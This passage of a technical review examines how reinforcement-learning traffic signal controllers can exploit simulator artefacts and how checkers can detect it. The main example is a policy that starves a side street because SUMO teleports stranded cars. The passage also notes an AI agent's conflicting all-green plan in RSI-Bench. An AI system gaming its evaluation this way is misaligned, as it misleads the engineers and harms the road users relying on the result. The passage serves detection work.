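Here Ḡ is the average of the measured differences, and Q_α is the value below which a fraction α of the resampled averages fall. With α = 0.05, the true gap should be below U with about 95% confidence. Training stops when U is no larger than the user's limit. Otherwise the algorithm starts again with more simulators.

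Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator failed in 38 of 40 trials on the first machine and in all ten on the second. Policies trained on many simulators mostly worked without further training. These included policies from an older method that varies the simulator but lacks SPOTA's stopping rule, so the experiment is better evidence for varying the simulator than for the rule.

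For traffic signals, the method could detect a policy that has adapted too closely to one demand file or one kind of driver. The learned controllers in the Ingolstadt comparison were trained and scored on the same 4,240 scheduled vehicles, although the seeds and incidents differed. Reference policies trained on other days' traffic could show whether reusing those vehicles affected the scores.

The method can't detect an artefact that all the sampled simulators share. If every one of them removes stuck vehicles after 300 seconds, the reference policies can gain from stranding the side street just as the candidate does. The estimated gap is then close to zero, and the candidate passes. Sampling more simulators with the same rule would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the sampled family covers the target, which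 nobody can guarantee for a real system.

Varying the artefact along with the other parameters may not be enough either. In the earlier side-street example, never serving the street gives a delay of 3,000 vehicle-seconds with teleporting and 19,800 without, while serving it gives 16,050 either way. If a fraction f of the sampled simulators have teleporting off, the average delay from never serving the street is 3,000 + 16,800f, so serving it is better only when f is above about 0.78. With an even split, training would still favour never serving the street, and SPOTA would accept the result. The checker therefore needs separate results for simulators with teleporting on and with it off, not just the average.

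A small gap can also mean that the training algorithm is weak. The bound assumes that the reference policies are the best possible, but reinforcement learning often finds worse ones, and policies that start from the candidate may keep behaving like it. The method would also take 55 training runs for ten reference policies over five rounds, whereas the on/off comparison needs none until the reliance estimate.

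### Looking at what the controller does

These averages don't show how a controller obtained its gain, so someone has to watch it run. A good place to start is the runs with the artefact off in which p did worst compared with the baseline. The most useful part is the five minutes before SUMO removed the first vehicle in the matching "on" run, for the reason given above. It also helps to watch the runs with the largest gains when the artefact is on, since an exploit that works well will appear among them.

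The checker can easily find starved movements by dividing, for each movement, the number of vehicles that drove across the stop line by the number that arrived. In the side-street example, this ratio is 0 under the policy that never serves the street and 1 under a normal plan. Counting every vehicle that leaves the lane would not work, because the count would include teleported cars.

If a controller starves a movement, retraining it with different teleport thresholds can test the cause. By the side-street calculation, a controller gains from stranding vehicles at thresholds of 300 and 600 seconds but no longer at about 1,200. If policies trained at the two lower thresholds starve the street and those trained at a clearly higher one serve it, the cause is very probably the simulator's removal of stranded vehicles. If they all starve it, the cause is more likely the reward or what the controller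 can detect.

Comparing a learned policy with a trusted controller can catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but comparing the phases they choose can miss a serious problem. Suppose that the side street needs 13 seconds of the main road's time every six minutes. A policy that never serves the side street still runs the same phase as the trusted plan about 96% of the time. With teleporting on, however, a car is waiting on the side street 83% of the time under this policy, compared with perhaps 3% under a plan that serves each car within ten seconds.

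*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends comparing the situations that two policies reach as well as their actions. It uses the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. The difference between policy p and a trusted policy b is then

χ² = Σ μ_p(s, a)² / μ_b(s, a) − 1

summed over all states and actions. It is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows quickly when p spends time in situations that b almost never reaches. As a rough illustration, χ² is about 24 if the only state is whether a car is waiting on the side street. Calculated from the shares of time that each phase runs, it is only about 0.04.

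The evidence that comparing states works better than comparing actions is mixed. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the study penalised policies for departing from a base policy that scored −72,600 on the true reward. A penalty on actions gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy, and a penalty on both states and actions gave −47,600. In the highway merge, the combined penalty had a much smaller advantage, scoring −1,150 against −1,290 for actions alone. A penalty on states alone scored −2,180 there, barely better than the base policy. Comparing both states and actions therefore seems best for traffic.

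Real junctions have too many possible states to count, so *Correlated Proxies* trains a second neural network to classify which of the two policies produced a given state. A checker could use the same kind of network to find the states most typical of p and least typical of the trusted plan, then replay them. Some will show genuine improvements, since a controller that never departed from the existing plan could not beat it. A person still has to judge whether each one would make sense with real drivers.

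## Running the controller in a second simulator

Switching artefacts off one at a time works only for artefacts the checker already suspects. A second simulator changes many rules at once, so it can expose a dependence that nobody thought to look for. In a sim-to-sim test, the controller trains in one simulator and then runs in another with the same junctions and demand. Running it there without further training is called direct transfer.

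Running the controller in a second simulator could reveal the problem in the side-street example, where the controller did well only because SUMO removed the cars that the controller never served. In a simulator that leaves stranded cars in place, it would perform worse than an ordinary signal plan.

To detect a controller that relies on teleporting, researchers have to train it in SUMO with the teleport rule on and score it in a simulator where stranded cars stay put. The main transfer studies with CityFlow and SUMO do the reverse, training in CityFlow and scoring in SUMO. A controller trained where stranded cars stay put can't have learned to rely on their removal, and testing it in SUMO with the teleport rule on could only inflate its score.

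### How CityFlow and SUMO differ

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *CityFlow*, describe a simulator built to train signal controllers quickly. Its cars follow a variant of SUMO's default car-following rule, under which each driver goes as fast as possible while still being able to stop if the car in front brakes hard. The two programs differ more in what happens at junctions and in jams:

| | CityFlow | SUMO |
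|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | Cars follow a fixed path, and a rule at each point where two paths cross decides who goes first | Cars follow internal lanes, unless the user leaves these out |
| Collisions | The speed rule is meant to prevent them all | Rare, but by default the rear vehicle teleports |
| Stuck vehicles | Zhang and colleagues describe no removal rule | Teleported after 300 seconds by default |
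| Randomness | Only in vehicle priority | Also in how drivers choose their speed |

Zhang and colleagues don't give the details of the crossing rule or say whether cars stay out of a junction they can't leave. A checker can test for hidden removals by holding one approach at red for an hour of simulated time and counting the cars on it. In CityFlow's *Roadnet File Format*, a phase consists of a duration and a list of the movements that may go, with no separate entry for yellow. Whether changing phase loses time for traffic therefore depends on how the test software fills the time between two greens.

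A sim-to-sim test misses any artefact that both simulators share. In both SUMO and CityFlow, drivers whose paths cross inside the junction almost never crash. If a plan gave crossing streams a green light at the same time, as the AI agent's plan did in RSI-Bench, CityFlow's cars would probably take turns at the crossing points, much as SUMO's do, and the plan could pass. A score that leaves out cars waiting to enter will also overstate the controller's performance in both simulators if the checker uses the same formula in each.

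Agreement in light traffic is weak evidence that two simulators are interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues compared average trip durations in CityFlow and SUMO at 100 to 500 vehicles an hour and found differences of 0.04% to 1.06%. But trips took only about five seconds longer at the highest volume than at the lowest. There was hardly any queueing, so the rules for stuck cars and blocked exits had little chance to affect the results.

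In heavier traffic, SUMO's settings can substantially change a comparison between controllers. In *LibSignal*, Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022) present a software library that runs the same controllers in SUMO and CityFlow. To bring SUMO closer to CityFlow, they changed several of its settings, including switching off teleporting for stuck vehicles and stopping cars from changing route during a trip. On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, average travel time then rose from 301 to 535 seconds under a fixed plan and from 255 to 350 seconds under MaxPressure, so MaxPressure's lead grew from 46 to 185 seconds. In CityFlow, its lead was 324 seconds. Teleporting may have been clearing the fixed plan's jams in SUMO, but because they changed the settings all at once, it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the effect was due to teleporting.

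Mei and colleagues also trained the same algorithms from scratch in each simulator. On three junctions in Cologne, MPLight had the shortest travel time in CityFlow, at 52.9 seconds, compared with 56.6 for MaxPressure. In SUMO, MaxPressure came first with 59.6 seconds, and MPLight came fifth of nine with 96.1. Each policy ran only in the simulator it had trained in, so this isn't a transfer test, and luck in training may explain part of the difference. Still, a lead of about four seconds in one simulator is a poor guide to the ranking in the other.

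CityFlow's speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid SUMO. In the same study, training IDQN for one junction took about 41 minutes in CityFlow and 62 minutes in SUMO through Libsumo, its faster interface. Training took more than eight hours through TraCI, the slower interface.

### Whether the two simulators produce the same traffic

A controller reacts to the queues and vehicle counts on each lane at each moment, so these need to match between the simulators, not just average travel time. Chen, Carley and colleagues (2023) compared them directly in *Purpose in the Machine*, using fixed signal plans and giving each vehicle the same route in both simulators.

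The experiment varied four things: the car-following model (five versions), how aggressively people drive (six), how small a gap drivers accept when changing lanes (five), and the road network (two). Each of the 300 combinations was run nine times. The whole experiment was done twice, first with a congested and an uncongested grid of 16 junctions, then with one and seven signalled junctions in Ingolstadt.

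Six of the eight measures are root mean squared errors in travel time, waiting time, vehicles per lane, queued vehicles per lane, speed and acceleration. A root mean squared error gives the typical size of a difference, weighting large differences more heavily. The other two measures are Kullback–Leibler divergences, one comparing how vehicles are spread over the network and the other comparing how queued vehicles are. If p is a lane's share of the vehicles in one simulator and q is its share in the other, the divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all lanes. It is zero when all the shares match.

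All eight measures were significantly above zero in every combination, with p-values far below 0.001. That result was almost guaranteed, because none of these measures can be negative and any difference pushes the average above zero. Comparing two runs of SUMO with different random seeds would probably also give a significant result.

The size of the differences is more informative. In the reference setting, the typical error in a vehicle's travel time was about 1,719 seconds on the congested grid and 828 on the uncongested one. In Ingolstadt, it was about 899 seconds with one junction and 2,164 with seven. These errors are very large, but without a comparison between SUMO runs, it isn't clear how much comes from ordinary randomness.

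Chen and colleagues also copied SUMO's car-following rule into CityFlow, which generally made no significant difference. The disagreement must therefore come mostly from other causes, and they suggest the order of each program's calculations, the effects of signals, randomness and other driver behaviour. They didn't vary the rules for junctions or stuck vehicles separately, so they couldn't measure what those rules contribute.

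The experiment did not test a learned controller, but its results affect how such a test should be interpreted. Travel times in the two simulators matched better on the uncongested grid than on the congested one, while speeds and accelerations matched worse. Two simulators can therefore agree more closely on travel time, the usual score, while giving a controller less similar inputs. A controller may then fail in the second simulator because the inputs are unfamiliar, even if it never relied on an artefact of the first.

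Chen and colleagues suggest training a first version in CityFlow and refining it in SUMO, which models more detail. This is a sensible way to save time, but the controller would finish its training by adapting to SUMO's rules, including teleporting if it is on, so it would need its final test outside SUMO.

### What Sim2Signal tested

Sim2Signal is the largest transfer test of signal controllers so far. Al Rafi and colleagues trained two controllers, DQN and PressLight, in CityFlow and ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real road. They used ten road networks from Cologne, Ingolstadt, Hangzhou, and Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, and tested the controllers under 33 changes to the SUMO simulation. They also tested 18 methods meant to help a controller cope with such changes, and report 3,760 runs in total.

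They sort the changes by the part of the control loop that they disturb:

| Gap | What changes in SUMO | Settings | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, failed detectors, a shorter detection range, or all three | 16 | Reconstructing the true readings |
| Action | Phases start 20 to 60 seconds late, or field rules restrict phase changes | 9 | Predicting the traffic at the moment the phase starts; training under varied phase rules and filtering out forbidden requests |
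| Transition | Cars accelerate, brake and follow differently | 4 | Four of five methods, about equally |
| Reward | The score weights delay, emissions, safety or fairness differently | 4 | Estimating the new weights |

Delays in carrying out actions hurt performance the most, but they were also the easiest problem to correct. The controllers made a decision every ten seconds, so with a 60-second delay, six requests were always waiting to take effect. Two methods, Delayed-Q and PRLight, predict the traffic at the time the requested phase will start. They removed most of the loss, even though they assumed a 20-second delay throughout. Another method trained under the same delay but still acted on the current traffic. It recovered far less of the loss, so training with the delay was evidently not enough without prediction.

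More generally, methods that estimate what has changed did better than methods that teach the controller to ignore the change. For noisy or missing readings, a network that reconstructs the true vehicle counts had the best typical result, beating four methods that try to find a description of the traffic that the disturbance doesn't affect. But when vehicle behaviour changed, training on many kinds of driver worked about as well as estimating the new kind. And for the reward gap, the winning method had a built-in advantage because it kept the original policy as a fallback, so it could never do worse than direct transfer.

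Outside the action gap, no method helped on every network and in every setting. At the single junction in Bullhead City, DQN averaged 118 seconds in CityFlow but 2,333 in SUMO when detectors reached only 100 metres from the stop line. Reconstructing the readings brought this down to 127 seconds. At the single junction in Ingolstadt, DQN was only 9 seconds slower in SUMO than in CityFlow under light sensor noise. Randomising the sensor errors during training, which should have made the controller more robust, increased that difference to 78 seconds.

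The Bullhead City collapse also shows why a transfer test needs a simple baseline. MaxPressure averaged 123 seconds with the same shortened detectors, so the junction was still manageable and the fault lay in the policy DQN had learned.

These results make the 18 methods look somewhat better than they are, because for most of the gaps Al Rafi and colleagues averaged the five best versions they evaluated in SUMO. They also trained with a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

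The benchmark's fairness score had a flaw that was found while the benchmark was being built. The score originally combined queue length with the difference in how many vehicles each approach had served. In gridlock, no vehicles are served, so that difference is close to zero, and a gridlocked policy scored better than a fair one. Adding waiting time to the score fixed this. A second simulator would not have revealed the flaw, because the difference is close to zero during gridlock in any simulator.

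### Why Sim2Signal can't settle the question of exploits

Al Rafi and colleagues wanted to measure each gap separately, so they first made the two simulators agree by adjusting the vehicle settings and selecting a trained controller whose travel time matched in both. The remaining differences ranged from 0.3 to 19 seconds. This design suits their purpose but makes exploits harder to find. If a policy did well in CityFlow only because of an artefact there, it would probably do worse in SUMO, and they would tend to reject it before the benchmark began.

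None of the 33 settings tests teleporting or internal lanes separately. The benchmark's design appendix details vehicle parameters, sensor errors and reward weights, but omits the teleporting and internal-lane options. Sim2Signal runs on LibSignal, whose 2022 version turned off teleporting for stuck vehicles. If Al Rafi and colleagues kept that option off, neither simulator removed stuck vehicles, and the benchmark provides no evidence about the effect of removing them.

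Their published averages do allow a different comparison. They matched the learned controllers across the two simulators but not the fixed plan, which gives each phase 30 seconds. Subtracting DQN's average travel time from the fixed plan's gives its gain in each simulator, before any of the 33 changes:

| Network | Gain in CityFlow (s) | Gain in SUMO (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, 1 junction | 438 | 163 |
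| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 377 | 200 |
| Bullhead City, 3 junctions | 210 | 49 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 75 | 51 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 66 | 56 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 54 | 59 |
| Tempe, 1 junction | 49 | 47 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 34 | 98 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 30 | 24 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 junction | 11 | 18 |

DQN beat the fixed plan everywhere in both simulators, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the simulator. At the single Hangzhou junction, the gain was 63% smaller in SUMO than in CityFlow. Nearly all of the difference came from the fixed plan, which averaged 552 seconds in CityFlow and 277 in SUMO, while DQN was only 0.3 seconds slower in SUMO.

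Teleporting probably doesn't explain the difference in travel time between the two simulators. Mei and colleagues turned it off for stuck vehicles and still found travel times of 553 seconds in CityFlow and 271 in SUMO, on what appears to be the same junction. The simulators may differ in how they time vehicles that are waiting to enter, so a checker should calculate travel time in both from the same list of scheduled departures.

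### Training methods meant to close the gap

Developers sometimes cite one of these training methods as a reason to expect a controller to transfer. Whether the method would also remove an exploit depends on how it works.

Grounded action transformation makes the training simulator behave more like the target, which may be the real road or a second simulator. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, describe the steps. First, the policy runs in the target and records what happened after each action. A forward model f learns from these records to predict the next traffic state in the target. An inverse model h learns, from data in the training simulator, which action there leads from one state to another. During training, when the policy chooses action a in state s, the simulator carries out

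â = h(s, f(s, a))

instead. The policy thus learns what its own choice would have led to in the target.

Suppose a green phase lets five cars through in the training simulator but only three in snow. The forward model predicts three. The inverse model then selects a phase that would let about three cars through in the simulator, and the simulator runs that phase. The match is often rough because there are only a few phases.

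With several junctions, a junction's next state also depends on what its neighbours do. Turnau and colleagues' version, JL-GAT, therefore gives each junction's models the states and actions of nearby junctions. It computes each replacement action as if the neighbours will keep their original actions, so if two neighbours replace their actions at once, both replacements are based on wrong information. JL-GAT avoids most of these clashes by having junctions take turns replacing their actions, or by replacing each action only with a certain probability.

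Turnau and colleagues trained in CityFlow and tested in SUMO with vehicle settings that imitate rain and snow. The table gives the increase in average travel time from CityFlow to SUMO, with the probability version of JL-GAT:

| Test | Direct transfer (s) | JL-GAT (s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, rain | 188.6 | 141.8 | 25% |
| 3 junctions, snow | 352.0 | 334.9 | 5% |
| 16 junctions, rain | 158.4 | 139.9 | 12% |
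| 16 junctions, snow | 265.8 | 239.0 | 10% |

Most of the increase remained, but some of it was unavoidable, because traffic would be slower in snow even under a perfect controller. The JL-GAT figures also slightly overstate performance, because they come from the point in each training run with the best travel time in SUMO. In Sim2Signal's tests of changed driving, the basic form of the method recovered almost none of the lost performance.

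Grounding would reduce a general mismatch like slow starts in snow, but it couldn't stop a controller from stranding cars, because it can only replace one phase with another. If SUMO is about to teleport a car that would stay in the queue on a real street, the inverse model would need a phase that keeps it there. No phase does, because green lets the car drive away and red lets SUMO remove it.

Domain randomisation needs no data from the target. It changes the simulator's settings between training runs so that the policy learns to do well on average across them. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) ran an early test of the method on traffic signals in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*. They trained controllers in a SUMO model of a junction in Lemgo, Germany, and tested them in a model of the same junction in VISSIM, a commercial simulator. During training,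 they changed driver behaviour, vehicle properties, traffic volume and sensor errors every hour.

They also tried meta-learning, which prepares a policy to adapt quickly. Their method, MAML, treats each set of simulator settings as a separate task i with its own loss Lᵢ, a measure of how badly the policy does. It looks for starting parameters θ that work well after a small correction:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), with θ chosen to minimise Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

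Here α is the size of the correction. In the target, the policy then needs only a few more episodes to adjust.

| Training method | Queue in VISSIM (m) | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.7 | 206.2 | 3.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 | 136.6 | 3.4 |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 | 98.3 | 4.9 |
| Meta-learning, five more episodes in VISSIM | 9.5 | 101.0 | 4.7 |

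Domain randomisation cut vehicles' waiting time by about a third compared with ordinary training. Meta-learning cut it by about half, partly at the expense of pedestrians, and the extra episodes in VISSIM brought no further improvement on average. Müller and Sabatelli point out that the policy learned from noisy sensor readings in those episodes, which may have skewed what it learned. They don't report the controllers' scores in SUMO or a conventional plan's score in VISSIM, so readers can't calculate how much performance each controller lost in the move to VISSIM.

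Neither method reliably removes an exploit. Domain randomisation can do so only if it varies the artefact, and Müller and Sabatelli's list contains no rule for removing vehicles or for blocked junctions. Even then, the exploit may survive if the artefact is present in too many of the training simulators. Meta-learning could unlearn an exploit in the target if the behaviour makes traffic worse there and the reward reflects that. But five hours of traffic may be too little for a policy that has never tried serving the side street, and if the target has its own artefact, the policy may adapt to that instead.

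### How realistic SUMO's driving is

A third kind of simulator learns from recordings of real driving. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared SUMO with several of these on scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each simulator received one second of a real scene and simulated the next eight. SUMO scored 0.653 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, and SMART, the best learned simulator, scored 0.751. SUMO's biggest weakness was vehicle motion (speed, acceleration and turning), where it scored 0.33 against SMART's 0.44.

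SUMO did better over 60 seconds, with a collision rate of 0.5% and an off-road rate of 0.7%. The rates were 0.4% and 2.1% for SMART, and 25% and 15% for TrafficBots, another learned simulator. Small errors accumulate in learned simulators because each step builds on the last. In one scene, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and caused several collisions.

Liang measured how realistic the driving was, not signal control, and even the longer test ended well before SUMO's 300-second teleport threshold. So the results don't cover vehicle removal or queues that build up over an hour. Learned simulators could be useful for short tests of permissive left turns and clearance times, because their drivers make different mistakes from SUMO's. For now, they don't look stable enough to replace SUMO or CityFlow for scoring a controller over a full rush hour.

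### How to read a fail and a pass

A failed test shows that some part of the controller's performance depends on the first simulator, but it doesn't show which part. The checker should run at least two baselines in both simulators and compare those results first, because a gain can shrink without any change in the learned controller, as it did at the Hangzhou junction. If the baselines behave very differently in the second simulator, the cause may be a mistake in converting the road network or signal plan.

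If the baselines look normal and only the learned controller gets worse, the next step is to switch off the suspected artefact in the first simulator. Suppose a controller gains 40 seconds over the fixed plan in SUMO but only 10 in CityFlow. If turning off teleporting in SUMO also cuts the gain to about 10 seconds, teleporting probably explains most of the loss, though only the controller's behaviour can show that it learned to rely on teleporting. If the gain stays near 40, something else is the cause, perhaps unfamiliar inputs or differences in how the simulated vehicles drive.

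Passing a test in a second simulator is stronger evidence when the two simulators differ in the rules the controller might exploit and traffic is heavy enough to trigger them. For a controller trained in SUMO with teleporting on, that means testing in a simulator that leaves stuck vehicles in place, at a demand that caused removals in training. Longer runs also help, because the harm from stranding cars grows quickly when the simulator doesn't remove them.

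Passing in the second simulator doesn't show that the controller is free of exploits that depend on flaws both simulators share, such as overly careful drivers, a faulty reward or a detector blind spot. A pass is also much weaker evidence if the developers used the second simulator to choose or further train the policy, since the policy may then have adapted to both simulators. The developers should therefore settle on the final policy before anyone runs it in the second simulator.

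## Testing with signal hardware and scale models

A field controller may delay, alter or reject a policy's requests. Laboratory tests with a real controller show which of the policy's behaviors it would allow, although most of these tests still use simulated cars.

### What a field controller enforces

FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives typical values for the main limits:

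| Rule | Typical US value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | 2–15 s | Switching to a phase for a moment and back |
| Maximum green | 15–70 s after conflicting traffic calls for service | Holding one road at green while others wait |
| Yellow | About 3–6 s | Gaining green time from a short yellow |
| Red clearance | Often 0.5–2 s, optional | Starting a new stream before the old one has left |

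One formula for the red clearance is (W + L)/v, where W is the width of the junction, L the length of a vehicle and v its speed. For a 25-metre junction, a 6-metre vehicle and 50 km/h, this gives 2.2 seconds. Adding the 3.3 seconds of yellow calculated earlier for the same speed brings each phase change to 5.5 seconds.

Pedestrians require a minimum green time that many training simulations leave out, so policies trained without pedestrians have not had to plan for it. FHWA suggests at least 7 seconds of walk signal in typical conditions, then enough time to finish crossing, which is 17 seconds for an 18-metre road at a moderate walking pace. Someone who presses the button to cross the main road therefore keeps the side street green for about 24 seconds. In the earlier side-street example, stopping the main road for 13 seconds to let one car out caused about 1,605 vehicle-seconds of delay.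 With a pedestrian, the stop would last about 29 seconds and cause about 7,990 vehicle-seconds of delay.

US field controllers usually organise phases in two rings, each serving one phase at a time. Oregon DOT's design manual, *Signal Operation and Operational Approval*, numbers the main road's through phases 2 and 6 and its left-turn phases 1 and 5. The side street's through phases are 4 and 8, and its left-turn phases are 3 and 7. One ring runs phases 1 to 4 and the other runs 5 to 8. Both rings must move from the main road's phases to the side street's at the same time, at a point called a barrier.

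This structure permits eight pairs of phases, the same number of conflict-free pairs that a learned policy typically chooses from. Most learned policies therefore already request legal pairs, and the rings mainly restrict the order of those pairs.

### What happens if two conflicting lights turn green

A separate device, the conflict monitor, guards against equipment errors. If it detects a potential conflict, it makes the whole junction flash until a technician fixes the problem, according to *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, a help page from Jefferson County, Colorado. *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends flashing red in every direction. Florida's transport department (FDOT) allows the monitor to start the flashing at any time, so drivers may not get a yellow first.

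The field controller should reject the all-green plan from RSI-Bench, and if it didn't, the monitor would shut down normal operation. Both devices allow permissive left turns, because engineers approve the combination of left turns and oncoming traffic in advance and the monitor doesn't check whether turning drivers can find a safe gap.

### Starving a side street within the rules

The maximum green can protect a side street from a policy that never serves it, but only if the field controller has a call for that street, meaning a record that someone is waiting. According to FHWA, the timer starts only when there is a call from conflicting traffic, and an actuated controller (one that responds to detectors) can skip a phase that has no call. The field controller ends the main road's green within the maximum if a detector places a call for each car on the side street. But if calls come only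 from the learned policy, and it never requests the side street, the timer never starts.

One remedy is a setting called recall, which places a call for a phase whenever a conflicting phase is running. Recall can take too much green time from the main road. If serving the side street takes 17 seconds, including the phase changes, and the main road's green lasts at most 60 seconds, the main road has green at most 78% of the time. In the side-street example, it needs 95%. A working detector is better there, because the field controller then interrupts the main road only when a car is waiting.

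Even with every call in place, a policy can give a busier side street too little green while staying within the signal's timing limits. Suppose 200 cars an hour arrive there in one lane. The policy holds the main road at green for the maximum of 60 seconds, gives the side street its minimum of 7 seconds, and loses 5 seconds at each change. By a rule of thumb in the FHWA manual, clearing n queued cars takes 3 + 2n seconds of green, so each side-street green serves two cars. The side street gets one green every 77 seconds, so after an hour about 94 cars have got through and 106 are waiting in a queue about 770 metres long.

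SUMO wouldn't teleport any of these cars for waiting at the light, because the car at the front waits only about 70 seconds, so a checker who looked only for teleports would miss the problem. The checker would also need to look at the growing queue and, once the queue filled the entry road, the number of vehicles that never entered the network.

### Putting a real field controller in the loop

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a simulator models the traffic and a real field controller runs the signals. Oregon DOT's *HILS Instruction Manual* explains that agencies use it to catch costly errors before new timings reach the street. For ordinary signal control, the hardware may make little difference. An older paper, *A Real-Time Simulation Environment for Evaluating Traffic Signal Systems*, found no statistically significant difference in traffic measures between a simulator's own control logic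 and real hardware.

Learned policies are harder to connect, because field controllers are built to run stored plans and a policy sends a new command every few seconds. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links the two. The team connected SUMO to an Econolite Cobalt, a commercial field controller, in a laboratory cabinet without lamps.

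When the policy chooses a pair of phases, the software first checks that they don't conflict and that no earlier command is still in progress. It then sends the command and reads the signal colours from the field controller ten times a second until they match the command. Meanwhile, it drops any new command. If the colours don't match within ten seconds, the software stops and waits for someone to reset it. It also stops if communication fails five times in a row or if the simulation falls behind real time five times in a row.

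Zhang and colleagues timed how long the software took to pass on each of 216 commands. The average was between 0.65 and 0.87 milliseconds, depending on the type of command. These times exclude the yellow and red clearance and the field controller's reply, which took about 7.5 milliseconds in the one command they show in detail. With 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of red, the software was busy for 5.18 to 5.20 seconds at every phase change. This is the delay that matters for a policy, and faster software would hardly shorten it.

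Those 5.2 seconds are a problem for a policy that decides every five seconds, as in *SPOTting the Future*. After each phase change, its next decision would arrive while the software was still busy, and the software would drop it. This only matters if the decision was to change phase again, in which case the policy would have to wait another five seconds. In the test bed, policies that choose phases decided every ten seconds, which avoids the problem but leaves less than five seconds of green in any interval that begins with a change.

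In the paper's 8-by-8 matrix for detecting conflicts, the 1s mark the eight pairs that may run together, including all four used in the experiment, but the paper says that a 1 marks a conflicting pair. The software presumably reads the matrix correctly, since the commands worked, but anyone reusing the design should send it some forbidden pairs and confirm that it rejects them.

The test bed also shows the gap in the maximum-green rule, because its software is the only source of calls and a simulated car waiting on a side street places none. The programmed phase order may not restrict a policy much either, since a field controller that skips phases without calls could move to almost any pair of phases the policy requests.

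The Minnesota Department of Transportation's report *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had already described a test bed in which the max-pressure rule ran the signals through a real Q-Free field controller, though Zhang and colleagues call theirs the first for this kind of control. Their experiment shows that the connection works, but they don't report queues or delays under any policy, so it doesn't show whether a learned controller keeps its gains when connected this way.

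Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes some simulation artefacts but not others. The real controller supplies the yellow and the red clearance, so a missing all-red phase in the simulation software no longer matters. But SUMO still moves the vehicles, and if it teleports one from a side street held at red, the field controller's log shows only a long, legal green on the main road. Counts of teleported and never-inserted vehicles are therefore as necessary here as in a software-only test.

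These tests are also slow, because the field controller runs in real time. Twenty-five one-hour runs take more than a day for each policy, and the 139 hours of simulated traffic used to train the policy in *SPOTting the Future* would take nearly six days. Small timing differences may make two runs with the same random seed diverge, which makes paired comparisons less precise. It is more practical to train with a software copy of the rules and use the hardware for a final set of runs.

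### A German junction with its engineers' rules

Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built an early software copy of this kind. Their tool, LemgoRL, models the cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians at the congested Lemgo junction that Müller and Sabatelli later used for their VISSIM test. The demand is based on a traffic count from a 70-minute afternoon rush hour.

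The learned policy chooses from seven phases used at the real junction. Every second, it sends its choice to a logic unit that traffic engineers wrote with LISA, a commercial program for designing signal control. The unit checks the request against the minimum green times, the clearance times and the permitted phase changes. If the request is illegal, the unit ignores it and keeps the current phase. If it is legal, the unit carries out the whole transition, including an all-red phase where the engineers require one.

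Müller and colleagues compared the learned policy with three simple alternatives over 20 runs:

| Controller | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) | Vehicle speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 37.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Greedy (shortest immediate queue) | 63.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Fixed plan | 96.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Random durations | 166.7 | 124.6 | 7.5 |

The learned policy cut vehicle waiting by 40% compared with the greedy rule and by 61% compared with the fixed plan, even with realistic rules in force. A policy can therefore make large gains in simulation without using illegal timings. But nobody ran the policy without the logic unit, so the results don't show how much the rules reduced its advantage.

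The comparison may also make the policy look better than it is. The policy was the best of 20 versions with different training settings, and it trained with the logic unit in place, so it could learn which requests the unit would accept. The greedy rule uses only the immediate queue and can't plan around a refusal. The waiting time appears to cover only the first vehicle in each lane, as in the reward, so it is a poor measure of the wait for drivers further back. Average speed was still highest under the fixed plan.

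A follow-up study gives a better idea of how the rules affect training. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of enforcing the same safety rules. In one, a safety layer intercepted illegal requests after the policy had made them. In the other, called action masking, the software removed the illegal options before the policy chose. A third version also masked changes that were legal but likely to annoy drivers. They trained each version five times:

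| Version | Average reward, all five policies | Average reward, best three | Vehicle wait, best three (s) | Pedestrian wait, best three (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | −962.5 | −749.1 | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Masking, safety rules | −720.7 | −707.1 | 53.3 | 18.7 |
| Masking, safety and comfort rules | −756.9 | −749.6 | 58.4 | 14.8 |

(Rewards closer to zero are better, and the waits are the longest in each lane or at each crossing, averaged.)

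Two of the five policies got stuck at much worse performance with the safety layer, but none did with masking. A policy that does badly under enforced rules may therefore have failed to learn well, even if the rules reduce performance only slightly. The comfort rules made the average reward about 5% worse.

Those rules targeted a behaviour that the safety logic allowed. The policy would stop east–west traffic and begin the all-red phase that comes before the north–south green. If more east–west cars arrived during those six or so seconds, it sometimes gave them green again, and the north–south drivers kept waiting. Müller and Sabatelli say this might be the best way to maximise the reward, though it is stressful for drivers.

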